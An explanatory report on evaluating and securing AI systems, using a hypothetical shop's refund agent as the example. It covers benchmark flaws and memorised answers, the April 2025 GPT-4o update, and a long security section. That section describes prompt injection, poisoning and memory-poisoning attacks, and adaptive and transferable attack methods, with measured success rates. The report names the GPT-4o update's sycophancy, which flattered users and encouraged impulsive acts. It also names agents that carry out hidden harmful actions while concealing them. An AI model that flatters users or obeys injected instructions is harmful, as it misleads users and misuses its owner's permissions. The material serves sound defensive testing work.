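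Fiedler got steadier results from a method called PPI++. It takes human marks on a sample of one model's outputs and adjusts them by the difference between the grader's verdicts on that sample and its verdicts on the whole test. Lee and colleagues object that existing methods, including some of this kind, can be biased when the marked sample differs from the test. PPI++ is therefore the safer choice if the shop can mark a random sample of the outputs under test, but if it has to collect faults from elsewhere to get enough of them, it needs the older formula.

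### When the test itself is wrong

Calibration treats the human answers as correct, but even carefully made tests contain many wrong answers. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of coding models. In each of its 500 problems, a model receives a description of a fault in a real program and must repair it, and hidden test programs check whether the repair works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the unfair ones.

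In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test passed only repairs that included a function named "get_annotation", although a correct repair could use any name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what was described, such as repairs to three faults when the description covered only one.

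The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, where flaws are most likely. But the 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16.4% of the full set is flawed, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per problem trying to extract remembered details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the task for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. A high score could therefore partly reflect memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

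It withdrew that recommendation within months. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. Investigator agents and, separately, five engineers per task then examined them. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass, which may be one reason why the best score was higher than the share of sound tasks, roughly 70%.

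OpenAI has a stake in how coding models are ranked, but another auditor reached a similar result. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a private audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, as expected from a count that excludes tests that are too easy to pass.

The refund shop's 500 emails can have the same defects. If its staff recorded the wrong decision on 3% of them, a perfect agent would appear to fail on 3% and exceed the 2% limit. Someone should reread every email where the agent disagrees with the recorded answer. They should also reread a sample of the emails where the two agree, because both may be wrong.

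### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A test can have correct answers and still measure something other than its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in a similar order, which should differ from the order on reasoning benchmarks.

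Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing tended to agree only weakly, while benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same one. The clearest case was the accuracy score on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, which ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models, so a buyer who sees a good bias score may be looking at evidence that the model reasons well.

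Weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that any one of them is invalid, because two sound tests may measure different parts of safety. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had to sort the benchmarks into concepts themselves because the documentation was uneven. Bean and colleagues also found gaps in documentation. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. A deployer can't fix these problems, but it can read twenty of a benchmark's questions and judge whether its own users would send similar ones.

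### NIST's guidance on the statistics

NIST issued two documents on benchmark evaluations in early 2026. The first, a draft open for comment until 31 March, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. The second, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), covers the statistics and shows that benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error.

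Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%. As an estimate for similar questions, the 80% has a margin of about 5.5 points either way, and rerunning the same questions won't reduce it. The shop wants to know about future emails, so it needs this margin. Now suppose a rival scores 84%, with 20 questions right that the first model got wrong and 12 wrong that it got right. The rival is better on this set, but the choice of questions could easily explain its lead. NIST warns of this outcome in *New Report*, the announcement of the second document. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

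Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that jointly estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. On results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, it often gave narrower margins of error than a simple average, but it requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. It also separates a language model's inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. The language models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic questions, but they answered each table question more consistently.

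When the shop picks its cases, it shouldn't assume that an email its clerks find easy will be easy for the agent. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, passed its tests because none of the graders was checking for sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

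OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives a fuller account of the update, which combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements.

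Before release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness with offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, but also high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. Its experts also talked to the model. Finally, it ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users.

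The offline results looked good because no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but it had not made any of that work part of the release process. The A/B test looked good because the people who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judged that test by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so thumbs-up ratings had helped both to train the model and to test it. Users who enjoy flattery will seldom mark it as a fault, so a larger A/B test with the same measures would only have given the same result with more confidence.

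Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against good numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

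OpenAI then changed its rules so that concerns about a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, can block a release, even if the evidence is only indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model first. It also said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

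These rules address the decision that went wrong, but OpenAI didn't say how strong an expert's unease must be to stop a release. If any doubt were enough, OpenAI would release few updates. A workable compromise is to delay the release for a few days and turn the doubt into a test. Testers who felt the model was too agreeable could have written 200 prompts in which the user is plainly mistaken, and counted how often the old and new versions agreed with the user. They should run such a test on the finished model, since the separate changes had all looked fine.

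### Output checks in live use

Output checks are meant to catch the mistakes that even a validated system makes. For an agent, they have to run before it acts, so they should cover any proposed action, such as a payment, as well as the reply.

The simplest check is a rule, such as one that makes the payment service refuse a second refund on the same order. A rule catches only the faults it describes, and it catches all of them if the records it relies on are right. Another kind of check looks up evidence, such as the order and the current returns policy, and compares it with the reply. This will catch an invented deadline but will approve a wrong one if the stored policy is out of date. A second model, or a clerk who knows more about the shop, can judge matters that no rule covers, such as whether a reply answers the question.

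Few published figures show how many faults these checks catch in live use. The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from tests of graders and reviewers, and it is a reason not to rely on either a second model or a person alone. The better of Fiedler's two graders had a J of about 0.65 on mathematics. If its two kinds of error were equally common, it would catch about 83% of faults and wrongly flag 17% of good answers. A business handling 10,000 replies a day would get nearly 1,700 false alarms. Under the same assumption, the grader would catch only about 59% of faults in Gemma's biology answers and wrongly flag 41% of the good ones.

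In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the investigator agents did so in 4.1%. The agents therefore seem to have overlooked many tests that accepted bad work. Human reviewers also miss many flaws. Three experts reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem in 2024, but later reviewers judged at least 82 of the problems they approved to be seriously flawed.

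Human and AI reviewers may make different mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The study found that AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the best-rated human reviewer but were less often factually correct. This suggests using a model to point out possible faults and a person to decide which are real. However, reviewing a scientific paper is very different from checking a refund, and the share of errors that reviewers caught can't be calculated because nobody knows how many the papers contained.

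If the grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and a clerk recognises three-quarters of the faults she reads, then of 114 faulty outputs a day, the grader flags 102 and the clerk stops about 77 of those, so 37 still reach customers. Together they catch about two-thirds of the faults, which is less than either would alone, because the clerk can stop a fault only if the grader has flagged it and she recognises it. But clerks read 300 outputs a day instead of 10,000, which at three minutes each takes 15 hours instead of 500.

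The shop can measure both catch rates on its own traffic. Staff can check the grader by reading a random sample of the outputs it passed. The shop can test the clerk by slipping known faults into the queue, with payments disabled, and counting how many she stops. It should repeat the clerk's test at the end of a shift and after some months, because a clerk who has seen two false alarms for every real fault may start to approve everything.

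## Testing a model's security before release

Result validation and output checks deal with mistakes that the refund agent makes by itself, not those an attacker causes on purpose. A low error rate on honest customers' emails is no evidence of security, because it is an average over the inputs people happen to send, while an attacker searches for inputs that make the agent fail.

Google and the security company Forcepoint have both found hidden instructions to AI agents on ordinary web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Some were pranks, but one included full details of a PayPal payment for the agent to make. Google counted 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, though neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

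### Deciding what to protect, and from whom

Security testers start with a threat model, which lists what is worth protecting, who might attack it and which inputs they control. For the refund agent it might begin like this:

| Worth protecting | Possible attacker | Inputs the attacker controls | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund money | A customer with a real order but no right to a refund | Email text, photographs | Can a message override the shop's refund rules? |
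| Refund money | A fraudster posing as a customer | Sender's address, email text | Will the system pay into a new account? |
| Other customers' details | Anyone who can send an email | Sender's address, email text | Will the agent open or reveal someone else's record? |
| Later decisions | A fraudster who plans ahead | Anything the agent stores as a note | Does text from one case affect the next? |
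| The limits of the refund rules | A group of refund fraudsters | Many slightly different requests | Can they work out what the agent never questions? |

Prompt injection is the most obvious threat here. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it has to read as a single stream of text, and it has no reliable way to keep them apart. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) distinguishes prompt injection, in which a third party plants the instructions, from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker. The shop's customers don't fit clearly into either category. The agent works for the shop but is supposed to act on customers' emails, so the shop can't tell it to ignore every instruction in them. The agent has to act on "please refund my lamp" and disregard anything in the same email about how to decide on the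 refund.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants examples in the data a model learns from or tampers with a model, tool or software library that the shop downloads. The resulting system may misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, and testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to try it. The shop should therefore put most of its effort into checking where each component came from and whether the file matches the one its supplier published. If the shop fine-tunes the model on old emails, those could also contain planted examples, because customers wrote them.

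An agent that keeps notes between sessions can also pick up false information after release. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a Forcepoint demonstration in which a travel assistant saved hidden text from a web page to its long-term memory as fact and later recommended the attacker's fake travel company. The shop can test for this by putting a false refund rule in one email and checking whether it affects the next customer.

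Extraction means using a system's answers to recover something private, such as customer records, the agent's standing instructions or its training examples. With enough queries, an attacker can also build a working imitation of the model. The shop should worry most about its customer records. For the bank, the problem is that someone who can submit thousands of slightly different credit applications may learn which fields raise the model's score.

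A successful prompt injection does serious harm when it lets the attacker misuse the agent's tools. The attacker gets the agent to use a legitimate permission for a purpose its owner would never approve. As Forcepoint points out, a browser assistant that can only summarise pages is low risk, while one that can send emails or make payments is a valuable target.

### Testing the model, then the whole system

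Tests of the model alone are fairly cheap and help the shop choose between models, but they don't show what an attack on the finished system would achieve. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini models with Google's other defences switched off, so the attack success rates they measured are not the rates an attacker would get against a Google product.

A system can also be insecure even when its model resists attacks. Suppose the shop has installed its program that releases a record only to the address that sent the email. Unless the mail server checks where a message came from, a fraudster can forge another customer's address and receive her order history without tricking the model. Testers will find this flaw only if they attack a copy of the complete system, with its real permissions, where a successful attack can't move real money.

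The complete system may include a detector that reads each email and blocks suspected attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models as detectors on web pages. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra best balanced catching attacks with avoiding false alarms, but it still flagged about one harmless page in seven. If the rate were the same on emails, the shop would block about 1,400 honest customers a day. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained for this task flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of harmless pages, depending on the page format. Several of these researchers work at Perplexity, which makes a browser agent, so an independent test of their detector would be useful.

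A model can also recognise an attack and still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a hidden instruction during a task, the same model flagged the page as an attack in a separate test. If a model correctly identifies an email as malicious when asked, the shop therefore can't treat that as evidence that the agent would ignore the email.

### Why one success rate misleads

Developers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

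1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in *n* = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who sends a hundred emails, which costs almost nothing, will therefore probably succeed at least once.

Three sets of published tests show how far the formula holds in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan, a security firm. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The third set is from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes five attack tasks that staff tried 25 times each on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

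| Model | Success at one try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% |

Repeated tries always helped the attacker, but less than the formula predicts, because some targets are much harder than others. If an attack works 10% of the time in ten of 100 scenarios and never in the other 90, the average success rate is 1%. From that average, the formula predicts that the attacker will have succeeded in 63 scenarios after 100 tries at each, but the actual number will be about ten. The shop needs to know whether its own agent is one of the ten vulnerable cases. It should repeat each attack and report the success rate separately for each scenario, both after one try and after as many tries as a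 real attacker could make.

An average over different kinds of harm is also misleading. CAISI's 57% average success rate covered five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The malicious-script task succeeded often and could enable many further attacks. Data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because the consequences are much worse.

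Test results also depend on the goal that testers give the attacker. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares fixed goals with goals close to what the agent is already doing. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within three tries 2.3% of the time for fixed goals, 5.7% for harmful goals close to the task, and 32.4% for goals close to the task that were merely incorrect. The rates for Claude Opus 5 were lower, at 1.5%, 2.8% and 7.5%, but rose in the same order. This is a problem for the shop because an undeserved refund looks very much like the agent's normal work. Testing only whether attackers can make the agent delete files would miss its most likely weakness.

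TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) adds two more figures for GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI's own tests, about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into a chat and 3.77% for attacks through tools and outside content. A supplier could truthfully quote 0.05%, 3.77%, 20% or 32.4% for this model because the tests differ, but a buyer who hears only the 0.05% figure will greatly overestimate the model's security.

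### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

Many security tests replay a fixed list of known attacks, whereas a real attacker can see how the model responds, change the attack and try again. If the list has been published, the developer may also have trained the model on it.

CAISI and red teamers from the UK government's AI Security Institute compared existing attacks with new ones. They developed the new attacks against the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about the system.

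In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants, they achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Chen and colleagues set a tighter limit of 64 tries on each of 1,024 tasks. They started with instructions that someone had planted on real web pages and had a language model revise each one after every failure. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar test of PIGuard, a filter for prompt injections.

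| Target | Test | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 11% | 81% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard | *AutoDojo* | 0% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chen and colleagues | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | Chen and colleagues | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | Chen and colleagues | 0.59% | 95.41% |

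In Chen and colleagues' test, the adapted attacks also had up to 64 tries, so some of the increase could come from repetition alone. The formula for repeated tries gives the highest success rate that repetition could produce from a given average. For GPT-5.5, 64 tries at an average of 0.49% would give at most 27%, well below the measured 65%, so revising the attacks clearly helped. For Claude Sonnet 5, the maximum is 73%, so repetition alone could explain the measured 31%.

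The attacker also had an advantage over an outsider, because a second model analyzed the agent's whole run after each failure. A fraudster sees only the shop's reply and whether the money arrives. Attacks meant to make the agent change something, such as by sending a payment, were harder than attacks on its answer, and succeeded 7.90% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5. These rates are more relevant to the refund agent than the overall rates, but they are still much too high for a system that pays out money.

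The attacker's skill affects the result as much as its persistence does. Kurakin and colleagues had 16 copies of an attacking model work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and their best attempts. When three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in every scenario for 150 tries. When Argon attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within the full 320. Testing with only the weaker attackers would have missed these failures. These rates may overstate the risk of theft, because the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the task, so the model had no obvious harm to refuse.

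An unsuccessful search for attacks is therefore weak evidence of security. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against fixed attacks, reports that an automated attacker mostly failed to get even one success to learn from, and warns that such a failure "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

People have been better attackers than programs, but that seems to be changing. Nasr and colleagues found that people collectively succeeded in all of a selection of scenarios, while automated search succeeded in 69% of them. More recently, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from a public competition, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI was testing its own tool, and the two comparisons used different targets. Until there is better evidence, the shop should use both people and programs.

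### What public competitions add

Most organisations can't hire hundreds of attackers, but they can learn from competitions that recruit them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios included shopping, health care, finance and programming. In nearly all of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action, and usually the agent also had to give the user no sign of it in its final reply. The shop's testers therefore have another reason to check the payment records as well as the reply.

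Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). In an earlier Gray Swan competition, Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, there was about one violation in every 25 chats, but attackers succeeded against every agent tested.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, unlike a stranger writing to a shop. They also chose where to spend their effort, so small differences between models mean little. The large differences are still useful to a buyer, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that these differences did not simply follow the models' general ability.

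Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A fraudster can therefore develop an attack on his own model and try it on the shop's only once it works. Testers should also include attacks that have succeeded against the strongest models, since these are more likely to work on the model being tested.

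Models have improved since then. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, and Schneier gives a rate of 2.0% within 15 tries for Claude Opus 5 on another benchmark. Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. This contest is closer to what a deployer needs, though it still won't include the shop's own tools and rules.

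### Repairing and testing again

After each successful attack, the shop should look for the weakness that allowed it, because blocking one wording doesn't block the others. Many successful attacks may exploit only a few weaknesses. In the competition, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may conceal repeats of the same attack.

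As with ordinary faults, rerunning the old tests shows only that the repair works. The shop also needs new attacks, preferably from people who didn't see the first round and who know how the defences work. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers this information. Otherwise the result partly depends on how quickly testers can guess details that a patient attacker would have time to work out.

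The shop can define its acceptance criterion by how much testing effort the agent must withstand. For example, it might release the agent only if two experienced testers who know the defences spend five days attacking it, a strong current model makes 5,000 further attempts, and no attack gets money into a stranger's account or reveals another customer's record. It can't use a failure rate with 95% confidence, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. The rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1 in 2,000, but as Willison says, the failed attempts don't guarantee that the next attacker will fail.

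Suppliers' results can reduce this work if they are detailed enough. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers. Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.8 showed how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score and Google's for Gemini 3 models had no injection test. The shop should ask a supplier how many tries the attackers had, whether they could adapt, and which defences were on.

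### What the standards and taxonomies supply

Four widely used documents can help the shop plan these tests, and each does a different job.

| Document | What it supplies | How the shop could use it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Names for attacks, sorted by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, with known countermeasures | Check the threat model for missing types of attack |
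| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attackers' methods at each stage of an attack, with case studies | Plan attacks that combine several steps |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | A short list of the main risks in applications built on language models, with advice on prevention | Give developers a first checklist |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | Set terms for suppliers and check its own procedures |

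MITRE is a US nonprofit research organisation, and OWASP is an open community of software security specialists. NIST's November 2026 draft on attacks against agents will probably suit the refund agent better than the older taxonomy, which covers machine learning in general. Kurakin and colleagues cite the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list when they call prompt injection one of the top security risks for agents.

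ETSI, a European standards organisation, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, the preceding specification had 13 principles, divided into 72 items that an organisation can track from a system's design to the end of its life. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists poisoned data and indirect prompt injection among the risks the new standard addresses.

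None of the four can certify that a particular agent will withstand a particular attacker. The first three describe known attacks. An auditor could check whether the shop followed ETSI's requirements, but compliance would only be evidence about its procedures.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Even if the shop can't rule out a successful attack, it can limit the damage. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns prompt injection may never be properly mitigated, and that defenders can at best reduce its likelihood or impact. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences in the system around the model. A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions organisations that apply the principle of least privilege by giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

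Some evidence suggests that controls outside the model withstand attacks better than training or filters. Progent is a defence that restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), standard attacks against Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time, and attacks that took the defence into account succeeded 2.6% of the time. *AutoDojo* compared five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks, and adapted attacks weakened all of them except Progent. But the first test used a single handmade adaptive attack on a fairly weak model, and a better attacker might succeed more often.

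If the payment service enforces the refund agent's €200 ceiling and pays only to the original means of payment, a hijacked agent can't send a stranger's refund to the attacker. The shop could also limit the number of tries by passing an order to a clerk after three emails. An attack that works 1% of the time would then have about a 3% chance of succeeding per order, instead of 63% over a hundred emails. The limit helps less against an attacker who has practised elsewhere and needs only one try.

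These limits do little to stop a customer from talking the agent into an undeserved refund on her own order. One option is to have a model without tools read the email and fill in a form with the order number, the item and one of ten reasons for return, and then have an ordinary program apply the refund rules. The customer can still lie about the reason, as she could to a clerk, but no wording in her email can change the rules. The form can't record a request to return two lamps, exchange a third and keep the discount, so a person has to handle requests like that.

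The shop can estimate how much work such limits would add before it adopts them. Suppose the agent passes 1,200 of its 10,000 daily requests to clerks, and the shop has set a maximum of 2,000. If clerks must also approve every refund above €100, and this adds 600 requests at three minutes each, they need 30 more hours a day. If the threshold is €50 instead and adds 2,000 requests, they need 100 more hours, and the total of 3,200 requests exceeds the shop's maximum. The lower threshold would halve what an attacker can take from each order without a clerk's approval, but nearly a third of all requests would have to wait for a clerk.

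## Choosing scenarios that match the deployment environment

Scenario tests can show what the refund agent does when a payment fails halfway or a customer asks for an exchange. Permissions and spending limits reduce what an attacker can take, but they don't show this. The tests cover only the situations a tester chooses, and the possible situations are unlimited, so the tester needs a way to turn a description of the environment into a list short enough to run. Developers of driverless cars have the most detailed method for doing this, and much of it suits other systems.

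### The method used for driverless cars

Testers begin with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. DGITM's *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (2022), a guide from a French government transport department, quotes the industry standard SAE J3016, under which a driverless car's domain includes the environment, the place, the time and the traffic that must be present or absent. A robotaxi's domain might be city streets in Phoenix with speed limits up to 70 km/h, by day or night, without snow or flooding. Flooding can start during a trip, so testers also need scenarios in which the car leaves its domain and has to stop safely.

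Testers then describe each situation at three levels of detail:

| Level | What it contains | Driverless car | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A slower car cuts in ahead on a motorway | The payment service fails during a refund |
| Logical | A range for each detail | Gap of 5 to 50 m, other car up to 40 km/h slower | Refund of €1 to €200, failure before or after payment, delay of up to 2 minutes |
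| Concrete | One value for each detail | Gap of 15 m, other car 20 km/h slower | Refund of €80, failure after payment, delay of 30 seconds |

The concrete values determine how hard the test is. To avoid the slower car by braking alone, the driverless car must decelerate at about *v*²/(2*d*), where *v* is the difference in speed and *d* is the gap. For the values in the table, that is 1 m/s², or gentle braking. With a gap of 5 m and a difference of 40 km/h, it is 12 m/s², more than an ordinary car's tyres can deliver. Passing the easy case doesn't show that the car can pass harder ones, and the car can't fairly be expected to avoid the hardest collision by braking. A tester who reports that a car "handles cut-ins" should therefore state the gaps and speed differences it handled.

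*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes filling the list systematically by combining 21 driving behaviours with the conditions in the domain, which produces families of scenarios with pass marks. The online shop could similarly combine its agent's permitted actions with the conditions in its claim, such as Polish emails or a slow payment service.

A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles*, the standard known as ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise because a specification left something out or because a part doesn't perform well enough. Engineers who use it sort situations by whether they know about them and whether the system handles them safely. For the refund agent, the four groups might look like this:

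| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A late furniture return, which the agent correctly refuses in tests | A payment service that pays but reports an error, after which the agent pays again |
| **Unknown** | An odd request that nobody has tried but the agent would handle well | A couple who share an email address, until someone thinks of them |

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a situation moves from unknown and unsafe to known and safe. A program generates layouts with clutter, narrow passages and hidden obstacles, and a navigation system tries to get through them in simulation. If the system crosses a safety boundary, the engineers have found an unsafe situation they didn't know about. They then change the system until the risk is acceptable, and the situation counts as known and safe.

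The engineers must also show that the remaining risk meets criteria they set beforehand. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), they must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and separately show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptable. After release, they keep checking whether their risk estimate was right.

### Standards and UN rules at the end of 2026

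ISO published the current edition of ISO 21448 in June 2022, and the second edition was still a working draft in July 2026. A related standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, covers only limited-access highways and excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the interface between people and the car. A robotaxi company can use the standard's method but has to find its own scenarios for junctions and passengers.

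In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving, in two versions. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. Under both, a manufacturer needs a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

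Regulation No. 185, on driverless vehicles, is still a draft, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would take effect in about a month. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the parties have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

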